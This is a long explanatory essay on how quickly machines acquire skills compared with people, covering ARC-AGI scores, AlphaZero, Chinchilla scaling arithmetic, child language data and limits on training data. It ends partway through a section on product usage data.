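# How Fast Machines Acquire Skills, and What Limits Them

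## What it means for a machine to acquire a skill, and how the rate is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its abilities from data or practice instead of from rules a programmer writes. Most of today's systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps to improve the network's outputs. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word on average.

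Figures for how fast machines learn can look contradictory. A chess program overtook one of the best conventional engines after four hours of training, but in those hours it played more games than a person could play in a thousand years. Interpreting such figures requires knowing which skill was measured, what kind of learning took place and what unit the rate is in.

A skill is success above a stated level on a stated range of tasks. "Beating a particular engine in most games from the normal starting position" is specific enough to count, but "chess" is not. Changing either the level or the range changes the rate, sometimes drastically. The technology company Cognizant tested a small network on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI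 1* (2026) reports that the network, which had 75 million parameters and was trained from scratch on a single chip, solved about 44% of the public test puzzles in a fast configuration that took 17 minutes. A fuller configuration solved about 76% and took a little over four hours, so raising the level from 44% to 76% multiplied the time by about fourteen. On the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a single model solved only about 17%, so it would not have acquired the skill at all if the standard were half the puzzles in both sets.

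### Four ways for a language model to learn

Suppose a company wants a language model to write queries in its own obscure database language. The model could come to do this in four ways.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model goes through a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (It reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token.) The model learns whatever helps with prediction, including grammar, arithmetic, a good deal of programming, and the query language if its manuals were in the text.

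Fine-tuning applies similar arithmetic to a much smaller set of chosen examples, here perhaps a few hundred questions paired with correct queries.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked answers. The model makes attempts at a task, each running from the prompt to the score. A verifier, either a program or another model, checks whether each attempt succeeded. If the task is to write a database query, the verifier could run the query and compare the result with the correct table. The update then makes the model more likely to do what scored well. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

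In-context learning changes no parameters. The model draws on text in its prompt, such as a pasted manual, while producing the answer. Recent models extend this considerably by writing out pages of working before they answer, so that their own hypotheses and corrections become part of the text they draw on. A skill picked up this way lasts only as long as the text remains in the context, whereas the other three ways alter the weights, so every later copy of the model has the skill.

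### Four units, and AlphaZero's nine hours

A rate of learning can be measured per example or attempt, per unit of computation, per unit of clock time or per unit of money spent. The common term "sample efficiency" refers only to how few examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a given level.

AlphaZero, which the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind built in 2017, is the standard illustration of how much the four measures can differ. It started with the rules of chess and random parameters, and improved by playing against itself. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours, 44 million games and 700,000 parameter updates, each using 4,096 positions. It overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional engines, after about four hours and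 300,000 updates. Training used 5,000 of Google's first-generation neural-network chips to play the games and a much smaller number of newer chips to update the parameters.

The nine-hour figure leaves out how much experience and computation AlphaZero's training took. The system finished about 1,360 games every second. The chips that played them ran for a total of 45,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed about five years. A person playing ten games a day would take 12,000 years to play as many. The amount of computation also varies from game to game. AlphaZero ran 800 simulated continuations before each move, so a game of 100 moves, counting both sides, could involve 80,000 of them. At an assumed dollar per chip-hour, the self-play would have cost $45,000, whether it ran on one chip for five years or 5,000 chips for nine hours. Adding chips shortens training without changing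 the amount of experience, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which more examples per update save little time.

The skill was also narrow. To learn shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, the same program started again from random parameters and needed another 24 million games and twelve hours.

At the other end of the scale, the hobbyist Vakde describes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* a small network that learned from about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card. Cognizant's fast configuration reached the same 44% in less than a fifth of the time, but it ran on a far more expensive chip, so the shorter time alone doesn't show that its network is a better learner.

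### Total and marginal learning

After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, people argued online about whether it was already as sample-efficient as a person. It was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, while a person who reads ten hours a week for twenty years, at 500 tokens a minute, reads roughly 300 million. By that comparison, GPT-3 seems to learn much less efficiently than a person. Once trained, though, it could often pick up a new text task from a handful of examples in the prompt, about as many as a person would need.

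Much of the disagreement went away once people distinguished total learning, which is everything a learner has gone through since it began, from marginal learning, which is what an already trained learner needs to add one more skill. GPT-3 required a lot of total learning but little marginal learning, and the difference is clearest in computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or roughly 3 × 10²³ in total for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Reading a prompt takes about two per parameter per token, so a thousand-token prompt full of examples takes around 3.5 × 10¹⁴, about a billionth as many.

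Some people still objected that a reader's twenty years also include speech and an enormous amount of visual input, so counting only text makes people seem to learn from less data than they do. Others replied that anyone who counts visual input must also count what people learn from it, such as walking and handling objects, none of which GPT-3 could do. The size of the gap between people and machines depends heavily on how one settles this disagreement.

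The marginal figure can also mislead, because a "new" task may be close to something the learner has met many times. A few examples then mostly show the learner which old skill to use. The tasks that GPT-3 picked up from a few examples were all text tasks. Even among those, the number of examples used depended on the method of learning. OpenAI's guidance recommended at least 500 examples to fine-tune the model for uses such as chatbots, while a prompt might hold five.

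### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, built a definition of intelligence on this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill by itself is a bad measure, Chollet argued, because a developer can buy almost any level of it with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. What deserves the name of intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into skill at tasks that its developers did not prepare it for. Leaving out some weighting terms, the formula is

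intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond the shortest program able to account for the practice material. The formula also takes a threshold of skill and a scope of tasks as given, as any statement about a skill must. Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a job. The ARC tests are a practical substitute that limits priors to things such as objects, simple geometry and basic physics, gives everyone the same small amount of experience, and compares results.

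The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the newest version, which consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and is not even told the goal. The score depends on actions, meaning moves that change the state of the game. Reasoning and tool use between moves are free. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level scores

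S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many as the person scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the last counts for a third of the score, so a model that never finishes it cannot score above 66.7% for that game. The final score is the average over all games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier technical report, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two differ somewhat, because the action count includes both moves made to learn the rules and moves made to carry out a plan the player already has.

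The claim that humans "solve 100%" means that at least two of ten first-time players finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. The human baseline used for scoring has also changed. At the March 2026 launch it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September the foundation described it as the median among players who completed the level.

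None of this can explain the change in machine scores during 2026. Every leading model scored below 1% in March. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score in July as 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then describes a jump with that model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports still higher results, announced on 4 December. The table gives scores on games that the foundation keeps private. In the common set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

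| Model | Reported in 2026 | Common set-up | With provider's adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

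By this measure, the best machines now learn unfamiliar games from less experience than people do. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But that run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Lowering the reasoning setting did not save money in the common set-up, where the medium setting cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while the highest cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%.

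It is harder to say how much of this is efficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula includes priors in the denominator and the score leaves them out. The score measures only marginal learning, and nobody has counted the learners' total learning. The foundation knows this danger from its older puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them and train on the solutions, after which a "new" puzzle requires very little adaptation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the ARC puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the published ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but still possible.

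### A puzzle solved with no change to the weights

If a model writes forty pages of working and correctly solves a kind of puzzle it has never seen, but its weights don't change, has it acquired a skill?

ARC researchers follow Chollet in counting a machine that infers a puzzle's rule from its demonstrations as having acquired a skill. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether high scores on ARC-AGI-1 reflect robust competence, treats the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. Because a skill covers a range of tasks, one correct grid is not enough to show that the solver has acquired it. The solver might have found a rule that fits that grid but fails on similar ones, so the study tests whether the rule carries over to closely related cases.

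Each ARC-AGI-3 game provides a range of tasks, since later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a compressed shorthand, recording which spot on the grid operated which control and in what order to use them. It started a game without this knowledge, and some levels later it was playing more efficiently than the human baseline. If the range is the remaining levels of that game, the model acquired a skill by playing.

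A skill stored in notes is fragile. If the notes are deleted, the model is back at the first level without anything it had learned, while a person who finished the game on Monday can probably still play it on Tuesday. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it kept only its visible notes and 98.6% when the adapter also kept its hidden reasoning. The weights were identical in both runs, so the difference came from what was kept between moves.

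A skill can outlast a session if it is saved in a file. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its inputs and records. In this harness, the model writes the rules of each game as a working program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With this help, and no training, Claude models reached about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Anyone can store such a program and give it to another copy of the model, though the skill then depends on both the model and the file.

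A reasonable test of whether a model acquired a skill by solving a puzzle is to give it a second puzzle of the same kind, along with whatever it kept from the first. If it now succeeds in fewer attempts or with less working, it acquired something the first time. If it has to write the same forty pages again, it was using its existing skill at working through unfamiliar puzzles, which it acquired in training. Most isolated feats of long reasoning probably use existing skills in this way. A company whose model works out the same trick in a million separate sessions pays for that work a million times, unless somebody saves the result or trains the next model on it.

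## How much experience machines and people need for the same skill

Leading language models train on far more words than any person hears or reads in a lifetime. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel puts the difference at close to a million to one. He concludes that people are on a different learning curve, which today's models could not reach just by getting bigger. Critics reply that the comparison is mostly unfair because a person brings a large brain and years of relevant knowledge to a new task. They think known techniques could close much of the remaining gap. Others agree with Patel that the gap is real, and think the brain uses an undiscovered learning algorithm.

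Patel assumes that a person hears and sees an average of 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words in eighteen years, and Patel uses a round figure of 200 million tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times the person's total, and the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

Children speak well long before eighteen, so some estimates count only the words heard in early childhood, which gives smaller totals. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses 30 to 40 million words by age three as a rough upper bound. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, estimates 105 million by age four, using a deliberately high rate of 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank,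 2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early development and 1 to 10 trillion for many modern models, so the models receive between ten thousand and a million times as many words.

All of these ratios compare learners who end up with different skills. A model trained on trillions of tokens also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and more facts than any person knows. To compare learning of the same skill, researchers have to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

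### What a model learns from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best model on no more than 100 million words. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an entry that went over its text ten times. It picked the grammatical sentence in a pair 78% of the time and scored 55% on a two-option test of basic world knowledge. Guessing would give 50% on both tests.

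The pattern is stronger with less text. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts from cameras that young children wore at home. The model trained on speech from all twenty English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens, scored 67% on a simpler grammar test and 50% on world knowledge, which is chance level. Models trained on little text also miss some grammar. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), models trained on fewer than 100 million words barely beat chance at forming questions, regardless of the kind of text.

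Frank found that word learning speeds up much more in children than in language models. Parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months marked on checklists the words their child could say. Frank modelled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to age raised to some power. If every hour of speech counted equally at every age, the power would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The fitted powers were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. For language models trained on 24 million words of speech to children, the equivalent power stayed around 1.

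This acceleration could occur because children's memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, because children use the language they already know to work out new words, or both. Only the second is learning to learn. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, which cannot separate the two causes, and the reports partly reflect how readily a child talks. Still, it is some of the best evidence that today's standard training lacks something children have, because the models in the comparison learned from the same kind of speech.

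The independent writer Gwern reads other matched comparisons differently, arguing in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that neural networks learn about as well as people or animals from small amounts of data when both start from the same point. Gwern's examples include experiments in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their visual abilities with a network's. Networks may well match animals at some visual tasks but fall behind children at language. If so, no single ratio describes the gap.

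### Evolution and the size of the genome

The human genome is too small for it to be literally true, as some people argue, that evolution did the pretraining over billions of years and a human lifetime is only the fine-tuning. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds two bits per pair, or about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes corresponds to one byte per pair.) Patel guesses that frontier models have roughly five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 5,000 gigabytes, more than 6,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. The genome also can't contain much of any particular language, since babies learn whichever one they hear.

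The genome could, however, hold a recipe for learning. Evolution might have set the layout of the brain, the rule by which connections change, and the things a child finds rewarding, such as company or novelty. Patel accepts this version of the argument, and a short recipe can greatly reduce the data needed. For example, many image-processing networks apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. This takes only a few lines of code, and it means the network doesn't have to learn to recognize edges separately in each part of the picture.

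If evolution contributed only a recipe, the evolutionary explanation resembles the view that machines lack an algorithm. Both imply that something compact makes people efficient learners, and that programmers could copy it if they knew what it was. Gwern is sceptical that it is a better rule for changing connections. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could plausibly follow, but in tests these have done no better than backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter should change. The remaining candidates are the brain's layout and its rewards, about which there is less evidence.

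### Sight, hearing and touch

Text is a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that all the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By that count, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would receive 200 to 2,000 times as much data as a person, rather than 100,000 times as much. Measured in raw bits, a child's input can exceed a model's. If the eyes send the brain ten million bits a second, a child receives about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits in twelve years of waking life, roughly ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens at four bits each.

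Gwern considers totals of the raw bits people receive meaningless because most of the input is redundant. A person who sits in front of a screen for an hour receives billions of bits but very little new information. Estimates of the useful content of a picture or a sound are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

People blind from birth miss most of the sensory data, measured in bits, that sighted people receive, yet they grow up as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't require sight. Deafblind people, who learn largely through touch, are stronger evidence that people can develop general abilities without most of that data. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still become fully general thinkers. Gwern, however, writes that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their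 ability to reason about unfamiliar problems often stays normal.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that people learn efficiently because they take in so much sensory data. The kind of data may still matter. A blind child picks things up, drops them, bumps into furniture and asks questions, while a text-only model has to learn how objects behave from what people happened to write about them. This difference would fit the near-chance scores of child-scale models on world knowledge. But attempts to give machines richer experience have so far been disappointing. Gwern notes that training on images as well as text has not greatly changed how fast models improve with scale, and that robotics data has not helped with other tasks.

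A child also chooses what to attend to, and in theory a learner that picks its own examples can learn from far fewer. Gwern doubts that this explains much either, since small children happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

### What players know before a game starts

Most comparisons between people and programs at video games match a player who already knows about keys, doors and falling with a network that starts from random parameters. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that knowledge helps people. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that changed how things looked or behaved but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version without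 being told the goal.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks (enemies look like coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
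| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average leaves out the people who quit, it understates the slowdown.

To check that the altered games weren't simply harder to see, the team also ran a reinforcement learning program designed to seek novelty on versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces did not significantly change its performance. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its image-processing layers were built to treat similar patterns alike.

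People's prior knowledge explains part of the gap. On a small game with ordinary graphics, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about four million, or 1,300 times as many. When the meaningful graphics were removed, people needed 6,500 and the ratio fell to about 600. If hiding every clue slowed people elevenfold here, as it did in the larger game, they would need about 33,000 presses, and the program would still need about 120 times as many. Some of the remaining gap comes from knowledge the experiment left in place, such as that things fall and that games have goals. Some comes from the program's design, since later programs that learn a simulator of the game and practise inside it need much less play.

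Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built human-like knowledge into a game-playing program called EMPA, described in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA starts with the assumption that a game consists of different kinds of objects, some of which pursue goals, and that rules determine what happens when two kinds touch. It finds the most probable set of rules given what it has seen, plans using that best guess, and seeks out contacts it hasn't yet observed. The team compared its efficiency with that of 300 people on 90 simple games, using a score that combined how many levels a player finished with how few steps it took. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 games. A standard deep reinforcement learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times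 less efficient on 22.

EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels, and its possible rules came from the same description language the games were written in, so the correct rules were always among those it considered. The experiment shows that ordinary probabilistic inference can learn as fast as people do when the starting assumptions fit the task, but it doesn't show how to get such assumptions for the world outside these games. Even with this prior knowledge, EMPA failed badly at many of the games when the team replaced its purposeful exploration with random moves.

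Pretraining can provide useful assumptions without anyone writing them by hand, and it probably helps explain how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games. Prior knowledge thus explains a good deal of the difference in marginal learning, but it can't explain the difference in total learning, because people acquire their own background knowledge from much less experience. Patel doubts that it fully explains even the marginal difference, since pretrained models still seem to need far more teaching than an educated person to add a skill such as a new programming language.

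### Brain size and the scaling law

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each one counts as a parameter, the brain is about twenty times the size of Patel's five-trillion-parameter model. Larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, so perhaps people learn from less data because their brains are big. Patel's reply uses a formula that relates a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. The loss is the average of −log *p* that pretraining reduces, so lower is better.

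Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The researchers estimated the constants *A*, *B* and *E* and the exponents *a* and *b* from the training runs. The formula is called the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

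Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%. The computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so it stays practically unchanged. The size penalty falls by *a*% of its value and the data penalty rises by *b*% of its value. If the developer has already found the best split, these changes must cancel, because otherwise a small shift one way or the other would lower the loss. The compute-optimal condition is therefore

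a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

(*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus.) At this point the size penalty equals *b*/*a* times the data penalty, so their sum is (1 + *b*/*a*) × B/D^b.

Now let *N* grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty alone can rise to that combined total without making the loss any worse. Because the data penalty shrinks as D^b grows, it reaches the higher value when the amount of data has fallen by a factor of

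(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The factor doesn't depend on the constants *A*, *B* and *E* or on the size of the budget. With the original exponents, *a* = 0.3392 and *b* = 0.2849, it is about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, give a factor of about 7. Patel's figure of about 10 is close enough that the argument doesn't change.

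For example, Chinchilla has a size penalty of about 0.082 and a data penalty of about 0.075 under the corrected constants. A model of unlimited size would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.157, which takes about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is still over 900 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. A brain is finite, so it would save less data. A model twenty times larger than the compute-optimal one would still need about a quarter of the data to reach the same loss.

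### What the calculation assumes

The factor of seven or eight applies only to a model that began at the compute-optimal ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter. A model trained at that ratio has too few parameters for its data, so it would gain more from unlimited size. With the corrected exponents and the same computation, it would need about 160 times less data. Some of the token counts in the comparison with people are therefore high for commercial reasons. Even so, dividing 20 trillion tokens by 160 leaves 125 billion, more than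 600 times the human figure.

The calculation also applies the formula at an extreme, where it is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter because their losses were much higher than the formula would predict. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow when researchers use it to predict larger training runs from smaller ones. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced much of the error to the assumption that size and data affect the loss independently. Their formula adds the two penalties and then raises the sum to a power, which predicts the most unbalanced runs better. The extra power doesn't change the argument above, because two models with equal loss still have equal sums. With the exponents they fitted to two collections of training runs,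 unlimited size gives a saving of a factor of about 8 for one and about 3 for the other, so brain size is still not enough to explain the difference between machines and people.

A different training method might do more. Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's figure for a person. With standard methods, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, because the larger one fitted quirks of its training text. Adding parameters helped steadily only after the team greatly strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. The team then combined this with ensembles, in which several separately trained models pool their predictions. They estimated that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match the best performance this combination could reach. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT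 Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving in data with an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens. Both methods also train on the same text repeatedly. These gains show that large models can learn more from little data than the Chinchilla calculation implies, but they are thousands of times too small to close the gap that Patel describes.

The formula is also hard to apply to a brain, because nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter or a thousand, or what counts as a token of experience. Loss is the wrong target too. People are bad at guessing the next token, probably worse than GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a model that matches a person's loss need not match their skill. And the formula's constants come from one kind of network trained on one kind of text. A learner with the same exponents but a *B* 67 times smaller would reach the same data penalty with 100,000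 times fewer tokens, since the data needed vary as *B*^(1/b). Better prior knowledge, better data or a better algorithm could each make *B* smaller. Patel is right that making today's models bigger would not make them as efficient as people, but the calculation doesn't show which of these other changes would.

Evidence from biology also suggests that size is only part of the answer. Gwern points out that brain size varies considerably between people with surprisingly little effect on intelligence, that some children develop well after surgeons remove half the brain, and that ravens and parrots do remarkable things with very small brains. Gwern proposes training enormous models on small, carefully chosen collections of text with unusually large parameter updates, in the hope that this forces them to find general rules instead of memorising. The idea is still speculative, and testing it would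 require models with trillions of parameters.

### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train their self-driving systems, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of general experience. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, so the estimate implies roughly 90 million to 900 million hours of data. Tesla's customers have driven around ten billion miles with its supervised system, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour, though this is not a count of the miles used in training.

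This comparison is unfair to the machine for two reasons unrelated to learning ability. First, a person with 20 hours of practice drives badly, and a driverless car has to drive much better. Second, the network has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If something like the Chinchilla formula holds for driving, a network this small needs far more data than a larger one to reach a given standard, and no amount of data will get it to some standards.

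A thought experiment removes both problems. Suppose we ran any known learning algorithm on a computer of any size and gave it eighteen years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. Could it drive as well as a person who had the same practice?

People who think an algorithm is missing say no known method could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice and at most eighteen years of earlier experience. They argue that car companies would have used such a method if it existed, because it would have been much easier than what they did. This inference is shaky, because the network might be far too large for a car and nobody has had much reason to build one. But the optimists' answer is also weaker than it sounds. One optimist gave 60% odds that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-learning program could learn to drive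 as well as a person, but allowed it about two years of real driving, hundreds of times more than 30 hours. The same optimist agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. A model already trained on trillions of tokens might learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, but its earlier training would exceed the eighteen-year limit.

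## Access to data, and what can be done when data are scarce

Because machines need so much experience, the supply of recorded experience limits which skills they can learn. For a model to learn a skill by imitation, records of the skill must exist, the company training the model must be allowed to use them, and they must show how someone did the work as well as the result. When people say a company "has the data" for a skill, they can mean any one of these three things.

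Programmers have publicly posted enormous amounts of code, along with manuals and answers to each other's questions. Permission to use it is less certain, since not every programmer attaches a licence that allows reuse. The records also show only part of the work. A repository's history usually shows when each finished change was added, but not the wrong guesses a programmer made while fixing a bug. Models can make up for some of this by practising, because a computer can run the code they write and check it.

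Companies hold plenty of records of their own work, such as drafts, spreadsheets and support tickets. Outside developers can't use these without an agreement, and the records often omit the phone call in which somebody made the decision.

Most robotics data don't exist until somebody pays to make them, which includes paying for the machine's time, repairing it and resetting the task after each attempt. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, distinguish data that are expensive to obtain, like these, from data that no budget can produce, such as more surviving fragments of ancient languages. Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but that robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. When a person steers the robot, the recording includes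 every motor command. Ordinary video of people working is far more plentiful, but it doesn't include the forces their hands apply.

Tacit skills are skills that people have but can't fully explain. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before the measurements change. The chart records the call to the doctor, but not what the nurse noticed. Developers pay experts to write out their reasoning, but this helps only to the extent that the experts are aware of how they do the task.

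### The stock of public text

The most recent full estimate, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), puts the stock of public, human-written text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the researchers' group, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expected developers to use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or earlier by training small models on unusually large amounts of it.

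Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, while Patel's figure for frontier models is tens to hundreds of trillions. A set of 20 trillion tokens would be about 7% of the central estimate of the stock, and one of 100 trillion would be a third. These shares are upper limits on the public text used, because a training set may also contain private, synthetic and repeated text.

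Repetition makes many published token counts hard to compare. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, therefore gives separate figures for the text available after cleaning, the distinct tokens in the final collection, and the tokens the model processed in training, including repeats. Accidental copies can be a bigger problem. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked from a well-known web collection of 4 trillion tokens, but about 80% were duplicates, and the version without them had 769 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens is already adjusted for quality and the value of repeating text, so multiplying it by the number of passes would count repetition twice.

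The supply of text is much smaller when developers need clear permission to use it. FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned English web pages, has over 15 trillion tokens, according to *ExPe* (2025). For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues gathered 8 terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text, which is roughly 2 trillion tokens at about four bytes per token, the approximation for English in *The Life of a Token* (2026). The Common Pile succeeded The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that went offline after criticism that it contained copyrighted books. Developers can also buy permission. Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human-written text* reported in June 2024 that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure good data and sometimes paying for it.

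According to figures cited by Kim and colleagues, the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples annually. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with four times the computation should use about twice as much text, so the demand for text roughly doubles every year.

### Data from a product in use

A product with many users generates data that the public web lacks. Each use shows what the user wanted, what the model did and whether the user kept the result.

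Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, published an account in September 2025 of how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the programmer either accepts a suggestion or ignores it. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, the expected score for making the suggestion is

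0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

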